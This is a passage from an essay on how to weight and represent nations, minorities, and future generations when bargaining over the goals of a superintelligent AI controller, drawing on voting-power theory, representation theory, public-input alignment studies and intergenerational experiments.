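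Nakada and Nakamura's coarse solutions help partly, because they can use several sets of weights at once. They rule out an outcome only if another is better under every set. If the designers accept both equal weights and population weights, the remaining outcomes give A 66 to 80 units, B 48 to 50 and C 30 to 46. B then has little reason to care which of these outcomes the designers choose, but A and C still have a serious dispute.

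### Equal states or equal people

Nations are the hardest case because there is strong support both for weighting states equally and for weighting people equally. States are equal in international law, and each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which is 129 if they all vote. The 129 least populous members together have less than a tenth of the world's people.

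In a bargain with equal weights, each state would receive the same share of a divisible surplus, so a citizen of Tuvalu would gain about 140,000 times as much as a citizen of India. Equal votes protect small states from decisions that larger states would otherwise impose on them, but this is a weaker reason for equal weights in a bargain with a status-quo floor, which already protects Tuvalu from losses.

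Equal weights would also encourage states to seek extra votes by having their parts counted as separate states. From 1945 the Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the UN General Assembly, because Ukraine and Belarus had their own seats even though Moscow governed both.

The Council of the European Union uses a double majority, which counts both states and population. Most decisions need the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so that a few large countries can't do it alone.

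If A, B and C were countries voting under the two percentage requirements, A and B could not pass anything without C, because together they have only 40% of the people. C could not pass anything alone, because it is one country of three. This might be a good rule for the final vote on whether to deploy the controller, but it cannot replace bargaining weights, because it determines which proposals pass, not how to divide a surplus.

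However, the two stages affect each other. *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2008) considers delegates who seek general agreement but know that any winning coalition could impose its own terms. A country's bargaining position then depends partly on how the delegates would vote if the talks failed. The paper uses the Nash solution to find a "neutral" voting rule for delegates who represent groups of different sizes, which differs from earlier recommendations.

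### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, Lionel Penrose argued that votes in proportion to population would give people in large countries too much influence. He was considering two-stage decisions, in which citizens vote yes or no within their country and a delegate then casts the country's vote in an assembly.

A citizen's vote matters in the first stage only if the other votes are tied. If $n$ people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose yes or no, the chance of a tie is roughly

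$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

A citizen's chance of deciding their country's vote is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 2,500 with four million. Each citizen of a country with four times as many people therefore has half the chance, so the country's delegate needs twice the chance of deciding the assembly's vote to compensate. In general, a delegate's voting power should be proportional to the square root of the country's population.

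Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, extend the question to choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. Each delegate takes the position of their country's median voter, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. If everybody's opinions are independent, a large country's median is usually close to the centre, so its delegate often decides the outcome even without many extra votes, and weights proportional to the square root of population are fair.

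But if opinions differ mainly between countries, a large country's median is no closer to the centre of overall opinion than a small one's, and weights have to be proportional to population. Kurz and colleagues find that fairly small differences between countries are enough to change the result. Citizens of a country share laws, news sources and often a religion, so disagreements about a controller's goals would probably follow national lines to some extent, which favours weighting by population.

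Penrose's reasoning also doesn't transfer directly to a Nash bargain. In a vote, extra weight matters only when it changes who can win, whereas in a Nash bargain every increase in a party's weight raises its share. If A, B and C decided by simple majority, population weights would let C decide everything, while square-root weights would let any two groups outvote the third, giving all three equal power. In a Nash bargain, square-root weights would leave the groups with about 72, 50 and 38 units, and each member of A would gain nearly two and a half times as much as each member of C. The square root might still be a reasonable compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally, but it would need a separate justification.

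The EU's experience suggests that countries would judge such formulas by what they stood to gain. Under the Treaty of Nice, votes in the Council roughly followed the square root of population. Germany had 8.2% of the votes and 15.9% of the people, while Malta had 0.9% of the votes and 0.1% of the people. A more proportional system later replaced this one, and Poland's leaders invoked Penrose's rule during the negotiations over it. Kurz and colleagues remark that politicians have cited the rule when it suited their interests. *Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers and Fair Decision Making* (Le Breton, Montero and Zaporozhets, 2012) examines decisions about how to divide resources, which are closer to bargaining over a surplus. It concludes that Germany should have received more weight than the other three large countries in the EU's earlier years.

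### Overlapping memberships

These models place everyone in exactly one group, but people belong to several. For example, a Brazilian Catholic who works for a bank could be counted through a country, a church and a company.

Suppose that 2 million of A's 10 million people also work for a company, D, that gets its own seat. With equal weights, each of the four parties gains 15 units. If each party divides its gain equally among its members, D's employees receive 3 units through A and 15 through D, or 9 units per million people. The rest of A's people gain 1.5 units per million, and C's gain 0.25. An employee of D therefore gains 36 times as much as a member of C.

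Population weights reduce the problem but do not remove it, because D's 2 million people still count twice, once in A and once in D. The designers could instead give each person one unit of weight to divide among their groups. If D's people assign half to A and half to D, the weights of A, B, C and D are 9, 30, 60 and 1 million. Everyone then gains 0.6 units per million people, as long as A distributes its gain in proportion to the weight each member assigned it. If A divides its gain equally among its citizens, D's people still gain more than anyone else.

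This method would need a record of everyone's memberships and a way for people to allocate their weight without pressure. An authoritarian government could order its citizens to assign all of it to the state. People in a persecuted minority may depend on a second membership, such as a church or an organisation in exile, to defend interests that their government ignores. Counting them twice would be unfair to others, but counting them only through the state might leave those interests out.

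### Minorities inside a party

Giving a nation a large weight does not ensure that all its people benefit. Before nation C can bargain, somebody has to combine the wishes of its 60 million people into one utility function. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the simple method of averaging those wishes.

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed estimating how much each participant cared about features such as a victim's age, averaging these estimates across participants, and having the car choose the option that scored best. Feffer and colleagues apply this method to a model population with a majority and a minority, each united in its preferences, and calculate how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree.

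Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more often. By the paper's formulas, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the groups disagree half of the time, but only about 13% if they disagree in five cases out of six. When the two groups want nearly opposite things, averaging mostly cancels out the minority's wishes.

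The results are worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches what the majority really wants. The majority therefore wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, though no stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the majority need not conspire to do this, because each member has the same reason to exaggerate.

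Using the median of each number instead of the average removes any individual's incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A random dictator drawn from the whole population would give the minority its way 30% of the time, and nobody would gain by lying. The usual objection is that this leaves too much to chance. In davidad's proposal the lottery only sets the disagreement point, so this objection is weaker. However, the result is proportional only if the lottery draws individuals rather than nations.

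The minority would be safer with its own seat, but giving every minority one would bring back the incentive to split. C could instead hold a second weighted bargain among its own people. If C gains 36 units under population weights, a minority of 18 million would receive 10.8 of them, the same per person as everyone else. C's government would have to accept a bargain it did not control, and a government that mistreats the minority would be the least likely to agree.

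## What makes someone a representative

Suppose that nation C's government persecutes its minority of 18 million, and has closed their schools and jailed their leaders. It refuses to let them bargain separately and insists on speaking for all 60 million people in the country. Few people would say that it represents the minority, yet it holds C's seat at the United Nations and signs treaties that bind them. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin traced such disagreements to the use of one word for several relationships.

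### Four tests for one government

One of these relationships is authorisation. Representatives have it if people with the right to appoint them did so beforehand, as voters appoint a member of parliament. C's government may have won an election, which would give it a plausible claim to act for the majority. Its claim to act for the minority is weaker, especially if it has taken away their right to vote. Pitkin traced this view of representation to Hobbes and objected that it puts no limits on what representatives do after their appointment. If authorisation were enough, the government could jail the minority's leaders and still represent the minority as fully as before.

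Accountability means that representatives have to answer afterwards for what they did, and that the people they represent can remove them. C's minority, with 30% of the voters, cannot remove a government that the other 70% support. A long-lasting bargain would weaken accountability for the majority too. If the controller runs for decades, voters can dismiss the ministers who agreed to its policy but will still have to live under that policy.

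A representative can also resemble the people represented, for example in language, religion or experience. But C's government could choose a negotiator from the minority because she never contradicts the government, and she would be of no use to the minority. Resemblance is worth more when the group chooses the person. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that resemblance helps most when a group distrusts outsiders, or when its interests are not yet established political issues on which it could instruct a representative. C's minority would probably be in both situations, since no election has yet settled what people want from a superintelligence.

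Pitkin gave most weight to acting for people, which means pursuing their interests while staying responsive to their wishes. A representative who often goes against those wishes needs a good reason based on the people's interests. C's government clearly fails this test. An exiled lawyer who has defended the minority for twenty years might pass it, although nobody appointed her. But she might want independence when most of the minority only want their schools back, and they would have no way to correct or dismiss her. Designers who gave her a seat would therefore need some evidence that the minority had chosen her or could replace her, as well as evidence of her good work.

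### Claims, delegates and trustees

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward, another political theorist, treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, which can accept or reject it. C's government and the exiled lawyer both claim to speak for the minority. Their audience includes the minority, but also other governments and the controller's designers, who might accept the government's claim because they need C's chips or territory. Saward considers a claim democratically legitimate if the people spoken for accept it in conditions that let them judge it freely.

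The designers could apply this test by giving every group a period before the solver runs to object to the person submitting its goals. In C, though, people who sign an objection might go to prison, so a lack of objections would be no evidence of the minority's views. A secret ballot run by outsiders or a survey of refugees would be better evidence. A successful objection would also need to have an effect, such as giving the minority a separate seat.

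A representative whom the minority accepts must still decide how closely to follow instructions. A *delegate* does what people tell her to do, while a *trustee* uses her own judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

Persecuted people have good reason to prefer a delegate who follows their instructions, because a government that closes their schools can say it is for their own good. But instructions can't cover everything the Open Agency Architecture requires, since it needs goals precise enough to score any policy the planner might produce, including ones nobody has imagined. If the minority has asked for clean rivers and open schools, its representative must still decide how much cleaner a river must be to justify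 opening a school a year later. She could follow instructions strictly on anything the minority wants to prohibit and use her judgment on other trade-offs, as long as she publishes her reasons.

### Turning a group into one utility function

A human delegation can arrive at a negotiation divided and work out its position as the talks go on. A bargaining solver needs C's utility function beforehand, and the method of combining people's wishes can decide the result even if everyone is honest. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. If the options are a road, a school and a clinic, the voters rank them as follows:

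| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Road | School | Clinic |
| 4 | Road | Clinic | School |
| 9 | School | Clinic | Road |
| 4 | Clinic | Road | School |
| 2 | Clinic | School | Road |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The clinic wins with 25 points, ahead of the school with 24 and the road with 20. Under instant runoff, the clinic drops out because it has the fewest first places, and the road then beats the school by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method compares two options at a time. A majority prefers the road to the school, another prefers the school to the clinic, and another prefers the clinic to the road. The method breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, the road's over the school, so the school wins.

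C's government could pick whichever of these methods gave the answer it wanted and truthfully say that it had used a respected one. The designers cannot insist on a perfect method, because Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They could require C to name its method before anyone sees the rankings. Even then, the solver would need more than a ranking. It needs a utility function, which also measures how much better one option is than another.

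Representatives can also gain by lying about their group's utilities. Multiplying all of C's utilities by ten would not help C, but other lies would. Suppose that A and B value every extra unit equally, while C's people are poor and value their gain at its square root, because the first few units matter most to them. If C's representative reports this truthfully, the solver gives A and B 24 units each and C only 12. If she says that C values every unit equally, each group gets 20, so C gains 8 units from the lie. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that when two risk-averse people divide a single good by the Nash solution, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims.

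She could also exaggerate what C would have without the controller. If she convinces the designers that C would hold 25 units instead of 10, the surplus appears to be only 45 units. The solver gives each group 15 of them, and C ends with 40 units instead of 30.

These lies benefit C's people at the expense of A and B, but C's government can also misreport in ways that hurt its own people. Suppose the minority holds 3 of C's 10 units in the baseline, and the government submits a utility function that counts only C's total. The bargain can then raise C from 10 units to 30, which satisfies the floor for C as a whole, while the government takes the minority's 3 units. To prevent this, the designers would have to apply the floor to groups within C, using information that doesn't come from C's government. For example, they might ask a random sample of C's people the elicitors' questions and compare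 the answers with the government's submission.

### Elections and lotteries

davidad's two examples of acceptable bargainers, elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, have nearly opposite strengths. Elections provide authorisation and accountability, but most parliaments are richer, older and more male than the people who elect them. A majority can also elect a government that persecutes everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting procedures that produce proportionally representative assemblies, in which a minority of 30% would get about 30% of the seats. They also mention *liquid democracy*, in which people hand their say to someone they trust, who may hand it on to somebody else. C's minority could then choose the exiled lawyer, provided that the government could not find out who had done so.

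Organisers draw the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, so an assembly of 100 people from C would have about 30 members from the minority. The members resemble the public, but nobody elected them or can vote them out. They also hear evidence and question experts, and some change their minds, so by the end they know more than the public and may no longer agree with it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that it would be undemocratic to expect everyone else to defer blindly to their conclusions.

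The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Small deliberating groups can be well informed but are less representative and reach fewer people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. Ireland combined the two. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The referendum gave the change the authority that the assembly lacked. A referendum would be much less useful to C's minority, who would probably lose it.

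### The two ARIA projects

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page describes Aviv Ovadya's project on public deliberation but reports no results. In such a process, citizens might discuss how often a power-grid controller may cut off homes to keep hospitals running, and engineers would then turn their answer into a condition that a computer can check. The citizens could not easily tell whether that condition matched what they had agreed, so someone would have to test it on concrete cases and show them the results. The foundation concedes in *Why focus on deliberative processes?* that current practice falls short of the promise of these processes.

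Markus Brill's project has produced mathematical results. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to when each person ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. Any number of options may pass, and somebody else chooses among them later. They give three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a united minority, or a clearly better option exists.

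Their preferred rule for the first two reasons, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, gives minorities a limited veto. Take an option $c$ that $s_c$ people accept, and a group of $|S|$ people who all find it unacceptable. Let $\mu$ be the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to $c$. The group can block $c$ if

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu$$

If C's 18 million minority members all reject an option that the other 42 million accept, the left-hand side is about 0.43, so they can block the option if it is among roughly the worst 43% for them. A simpler rule, with vetoes proportional to a group's size, would let them block only the worst 30%. The approval-weighted rule also rejects every option that fewer than half of the people accept.

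This veto would help C's minority only if its members filled in their own ballots, since a government voting on their behalf would never use it. Whether it helps also depends on who writes the list of options. The minority can block only a certain share of the list, so if the government writes the list, it could include many slightly different plans for closing schools, and some of them would survive the veto.

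Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people had judged AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of those cases, a simple majority rule accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto accepted an answer that fewer than half of the participants found acceptable. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake in any of the five datasets, as its design guarantees. However, the paper assumes that people report their views truthfully and leaves open whether they could gain by lying.

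ARIA also funded a paper on a method that needs much less information from representatives. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) assume that stakeholders only answer yes or no to proposed lotteries over ways of deploying an AI system. A stakeholder says yes if the lottery's expected value to them reaches a personal minimum, which could be the value of the system already in use. The paper's algorithm either finds a lottery that everybody accepts or proves that none exists. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to somebody, but all three stakeholders accept a lottery that picks the options with chances of 25%, 60% and 15%.

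A delegate could consult the people she represents about a yes-or-no question much more easily than about a utility function. But the algorithm assumes every answer is truthful, so a representative could reject acceptable lotteries to hold out for better ones. A single fanatic could also block every option, as with a strict floor.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. The organisers recruited a sample that reflected the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements on the online platform Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers then removed duplicates and statements with little agreement, and turned the rest into principles.

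Anthropic reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that about half of the public's principles overlapped with its own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic built this model for research, but it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), which Ovadya co-wrote, treats the experiment as an initial step. The paper's scale for collective decisions about AI runs from minimal consultation to substantive control.

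OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. Participants had to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, rather than asking participants to comment on the Spec directly. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

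OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns and suggested new rules. In the other, a researcher did this, and inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the final proposals with participants, and that relying so heavily on automation might not provide enough legitimacy.

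In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a follow-up that tries to explain why people preferred one answer to another. Participants in the 2025 study had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Dong and colleagues took their 319 cases from this work. OpenAI released the data as a research tool for diagnosing model behavior and understanding disagreement, not as rules its models must follow.

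The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version has criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but omits the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues accept that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A representative who reduced a nation's goals to a short list would face the same problem.

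In these studies, the participants resembled the wider public to some extent, but the public had not authorised them, and the companies decided what to do with their answers. OpenAI's sample would have excluded a member of C's minority who could not read English. The participants also had no say over whether the company should build the system at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that people should decide this collectively first, and then decide which data and training objectives to use. For technical choices, they suggest that civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public. That may be necessary, but the public would then need some way to choose or remove them.

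### AI models as proxies

It would be cheaper to have an AI model predict what people want and use its predictions in place of their answers. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a version of this for everyday decisions. Contractualism is the view that people should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. The paper suggests the Nash bargain as one way to define that ideal agreement, but working it out for every decision would be far too expensive. An AI system would therefore choose among cheaper methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, and would consult real people when the stakes justified it. If method $m$ leads to outcome $x_m$, the system picks the method that maximises

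$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain over what would happen without cooperation, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Subtracting a cost removes one of the Nash solution's advantages. If somebody multiplied all their utilities by ten, the product would grow tenfold while the cost stayed the same, so the system would spend more effort on decisions that affect them.

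Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases. In one, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. Half of the cases were hard because following the usual rule would prevent an outcome that benefited everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly all the cases right but wrote the most text. Models that followed rules wrote little and did poorly on the hard cases. Models that first chose between the two methods were accurate in most cases and wrote a moderate amount.

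Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, so a high score means that a model agreed with the researchers about what the absent collaborator would accept. The scores do not measure how well the models represented anyone. The researchers also suggest assigning a stakeholder to each AI system in a debate and letting a human committee accept or reject the result. This would add some accountability, but mainly to whoever appointed the committee.

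Other researchers have compared models' answers with those of the people they simulate. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results with "digital twins" built from people's detailed survey data. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so C's minority might get some of the least accurate proxies.

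The follow-up to OpenAI's study suggests that groups are easier to predict than individuals. When Hitzig and colleagues used the public's criteria to score new answers, the scores matched the crowd's overall ranking for about three quarters of answer pairs, but matched an individual participant's choice only a little over 60% of the time. A proxy could therefore describe the majority's position well and still miss what many people want.

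Newer models may be more accurate, but even a perfect prediction of the minority's views would not make a model their representative, because they did not appoint it and could not dismiss it. If C's government controlled the model, it could secretly change the answers, and the minority could not reject claims about their views that they had never heard. A model trained on what they said under persecution might also miss what they would ask for if they could speak and organise freely.

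A proxy would be more useful as a check on human representatives. If C's government submitted goals very different from those a model predicted for the minority, the designers would have a reason to investigate. People could also authorise a proxy, for example to answer routine questions, while keeping the right to inspect its answers and overrule them. It would then work much like a delegate, but only for living people, because people not yet born cannot correct it.

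## Representing future generations

The people of 2150 have a large stake in what a controller does with rivers, weapons and the climate, but they cannot appoint a representative or dismiss a bad one. This makes authorisation and accountability impossible. Nobody can choose a representative who resembles them either, because nobody knows what they will be like. A living person can still act for them, in Pitkin's sense of pursuing their interests, but they can never reject that person's claim to do so.

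Future generations have nothing to withhold, unlike a country that can delay an AI's controller by refusing to supply chips. Living people affect them, but they can't affect living people in return, so a bargain whose terms reflected power would give them nothing.

The number of future people also complicates Nash bargaining, because it depends partly on which policy the solver chooses. The solver chooses the policy with the largest product of gains. Suppose one policy leads to three people who gain 20 units each, and another leads to four people who gain 15 each. The products are 8,000 and 50,625, so the solver chooses the policy with four people. If the same gains are measured in tens of units, the products are 8 and about 5, and it chooses the policy with three. The Nash solution is independent of units only if every option has the same number of parties. Giving all future people a single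 seat avoids the problem by keeping that number fixed.

A controller that ran for decades would also influence what children grew up to want. A generation that had never seen a forest might not miss one, and a solver that counted only predicted satisfaction would record no loss. This is worse than the adaptive preferences Sen described, because training rewards any policy that scores well, including one that does so by teaching people to want little.

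### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called it the non-identity problem, and it runs as follows:

1. Each person grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm. If their parents had conceived a month later, the child would have been somebody else.
2. A large change in policy alters when people meet, move house and have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.
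3. Suppose that a society uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Two hundred years later life is much harder than it would have been, though still worth living.
4. The people alive then would never have existed if the society had conserved its resources, so depletion has not made any of them worse off.
5. If a choice can be wrong only by making some particular person worse off, depletion was not wrong.

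Parfit thought this conclusion was plainly mistaken and rejected the assumption in step 5. He held that it makes no moral difference whether the people with worse lives are the same people who would otherwise have had better ones. The philosopher David Boonin argued in 2014 that every attempt to avoid the conclusion fails and that people should accept it, however implausible it seems.

The status-quo floor relies on the assumption in step 5 because it compares person $i$'s utility under the controller with $b_i$, the same person's utility in the baseline. Someone who exists only because the controller changed the world has no $b_i$.

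The designers could leave out people who would not have existed in the baseline, but then the floor would place no limit on how badly those people live. They could set $b_i$ to zero for them, the value of a life only just worth living, but then the floor would permit almost any misery that left their lives barely worth living. They could also try to protect people who would have lived in the baseline and now never will. But if never existing counts as a loss, the floor forbids every policy, because any controller with large effects prevents somebody's conception.

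Suppose group C would have 10 units in 2150 without the controller. A policy drains C's groundwater to benefit people alive today, and C has 4 units in 2150 instead. One could still prove that no individual falls below the baseline, because none of C's members in 2150 would have existed in the baseline.

A controller that changed jobs, prices and travel all over the world would probably affect most conceptions within a year or so. People born from those conceptions would not have existed without the controller, so they would have no baseline of their own. About 130 million babies are born each year, so after 30 years this would be true of well over three billion living people. davidad's list includes a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. If that means people alive at the start, the number of people protected would fall as they died.

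Living people give their descendants some indirect protection, since a grandmother may count harm to her grandchildren as a loss to herself. But this protection fades over generations, and a filter that kept only people's preferences about themselves would remove it.

### Repairing the floor

To protect future people, the floor has to refer to whoever is alive at a given time. The simplest version is an impersonal minimum standard. For example, everyone living in C in 2150 must have clean water, enough food and freedom from violence. This doesn't require comparing a person's life with another life they might have led. However, it allows any decline that stops above the minimum, and a world with no people would satisfy it. The designers would need a separate condition that humanity continues, and a way to stop the controller from meeting the standard by discouraging births among people likely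 to be poor.

The designers could also attach the floor to positions instead of persons. The controller would then have to leave the poorest tenth of C's people in 2150 at least as well off as the poorest tenth would have been in the baseline, even if the two groups had no members in common. This version blocks the policy that drains C's groundwater. But if C's population doubles under the controller, 10 units for the group means half as much for each person, so the designers must choose whether the floor is a total or an amount per person.

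A floor for positions also requires forecasting what the world would be like without superintelligence more than a century from now. If the forecasters expect climate change to ruin C by 2150, the floor allows the controller to ruin it too. The original floor's simple justification, that nobody can complain of having lost anything, doesn't apply here, because a position is not a person who could complain. The designers would need another justification, such as a duty to pass on as much as one inherited.

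The economist Robert Solow argued in 1991 that living people owe their successors the capacity to be as well off as they are, but not any particular thing. In this spirit, the floor could preserve options, for example by forbidding the controller to exterminate a species, exhaust an aquifer or establish a constitution that nobody can amend. Preserving options is the best protection against a controller that shapes people's preferences, because people who later changed their minds could still choose differently. But nearly every action closes some option, and this controller's main purpose is to close off the option of building dangerous AI, so living people would have to decide which options matter.

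A short list of minimum standards and protected options would probably help the people of 2150 more than a floor for positions, because it does not depend on such a distant forecast. But it would not entitle them to any of the gains, since they would need a seat in the bargaining for that.

### One seat, many seats or a discount

In the running example, A, B and C divide a surplus of 60 units. We can add a fourth group, F, made up of everyone who will live later. F gains whatever part of the surplus the controller sets aside for it. Suppose A, B and C have 100 million living members in total, and nine more generations of the same size will follow, 30 years apart.

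F could have one seat beside the other three groups, or a weight based on its expected population. The designers could also discount that weight, so that people count for less the later they live. With a discount rate of $r$ a year, F's weight relative to all living people together is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{9} \frac{1}{(1+r)^{30k}}$$

| How future people count | Weight of F relative to the living | Units for the living | Units for F |
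|---|---|---|---|
| One seat out of four | 0.33 | 45 | 15 |
| By expected population | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| By population, discounted at 0.1% a year | 7.8 | 7 | 53 |
| By population, discounted at 1% a year | 2.7 | 16 | 44 |
| By population, discounted at 3% a year | 0.7 | 35 | 25 |

With one seat, F gets a quarter of the surplus, but each living person gains 27 times as much as each future person. Weighting by population treats everyone equally but leaves the living with a tenth of the surplus, which might not be enough to persuade them to build the controller. Their share also depends on a guess about how long humanity will last. If 99 generations follow instead of nine, the living get 0.6 units. At a discount rate of 1%, the same change raises F's share by less than one unit.

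Economists usually build a discount rate from two parts:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The term $\delta$ discounts people's well-being merely because it comes later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, who founded this approach in 1928, called such discounting ethically indefensible. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, set $\delta$ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The economist William Nordhaus preferred about 1.5%, which fits better with how people save and invest.

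In a bargain, the growth term should not affect F's weight, because a utility function that flattens as people get richer already accounts for growth. That leaves $\delta$, and the best reason to set it above zero is the chance of extinction. If $\delta$ is 3% a year, someone living 270 years from now counts for about one three-thousandth of a living person, a far steeper discount than any plausible risk of extinction from ordinary causes could justify.

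Whoever holds F's seat would control between a quarter and nine tenths of the surplus in these examples, and no future person could contradict her. A would therefore have a strong incentive to get one of its own people appointed. That person might then argue that investing in A's factories is best for future generations.

### Experiments with stand-ins

Researchers in Japan have tested how people behave when they represent future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, a 2026 paper on this method, traces it to an experiment that Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017. They divided 180 students into groups of three, with each group playing one generation in a sequence of five. Each group could share either 3,600 yen, which reduced the amount available to later groups by 900 yen, or 2,700 yen, which did not reduce it. In 35 of the 60 groups,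 the researchers told one member to negotiate for the later groups, for no extra pay.

The groups with this "imaginary future generation" chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The two ordinary members also became more sympathetic to that option. But about 30% of the representatives whose final position was clear supported the option that harmed the people they represented. The participants were students taking instructions from professors, so some may have done what they thought was expected.

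*Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2016) reported a similar game with 504 people in Bangladesh. The representative made no difference in Dhaka, the capital, where 12 of 42 groups with one chose the sustainable option, compared with 13 of 42 without. In rural villages the figures were 36 and 31 out of 42, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers pointed out that far fewer people in Dhaka were prosocial, meaning that they preferred outcomes that were good for both themselves and others. Yet in Japan the representative had made the most difference in groups where not everybody was prosocial. The representative may need at least one ally in the group to have an effect.

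A different method worked much better in Dhaka. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, asked all three members of each group to imagine being the next generation and agree on what they would request from the present one. The members then decided as the present generation, with a secret vote if the two answers differed. Of 48 groups, 39 chose the sustainable option. The comparison groups came from the earlier experiment, held more than a year before, so other differences may have contributed. However, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, also found an improvement when individuals played a version of the game alone.

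People can care more about some future people than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which people chose more sustainably when the benefits would go to later members of their own group. One of the studies compared successors from Japan and China. A representative of future generations might therefore look after their own group's descendants first, which is a reason to fill the seat with a panel from several groups.

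Sympathy for future generations also may not lead to action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter written as if from the future, in some cases by their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity.

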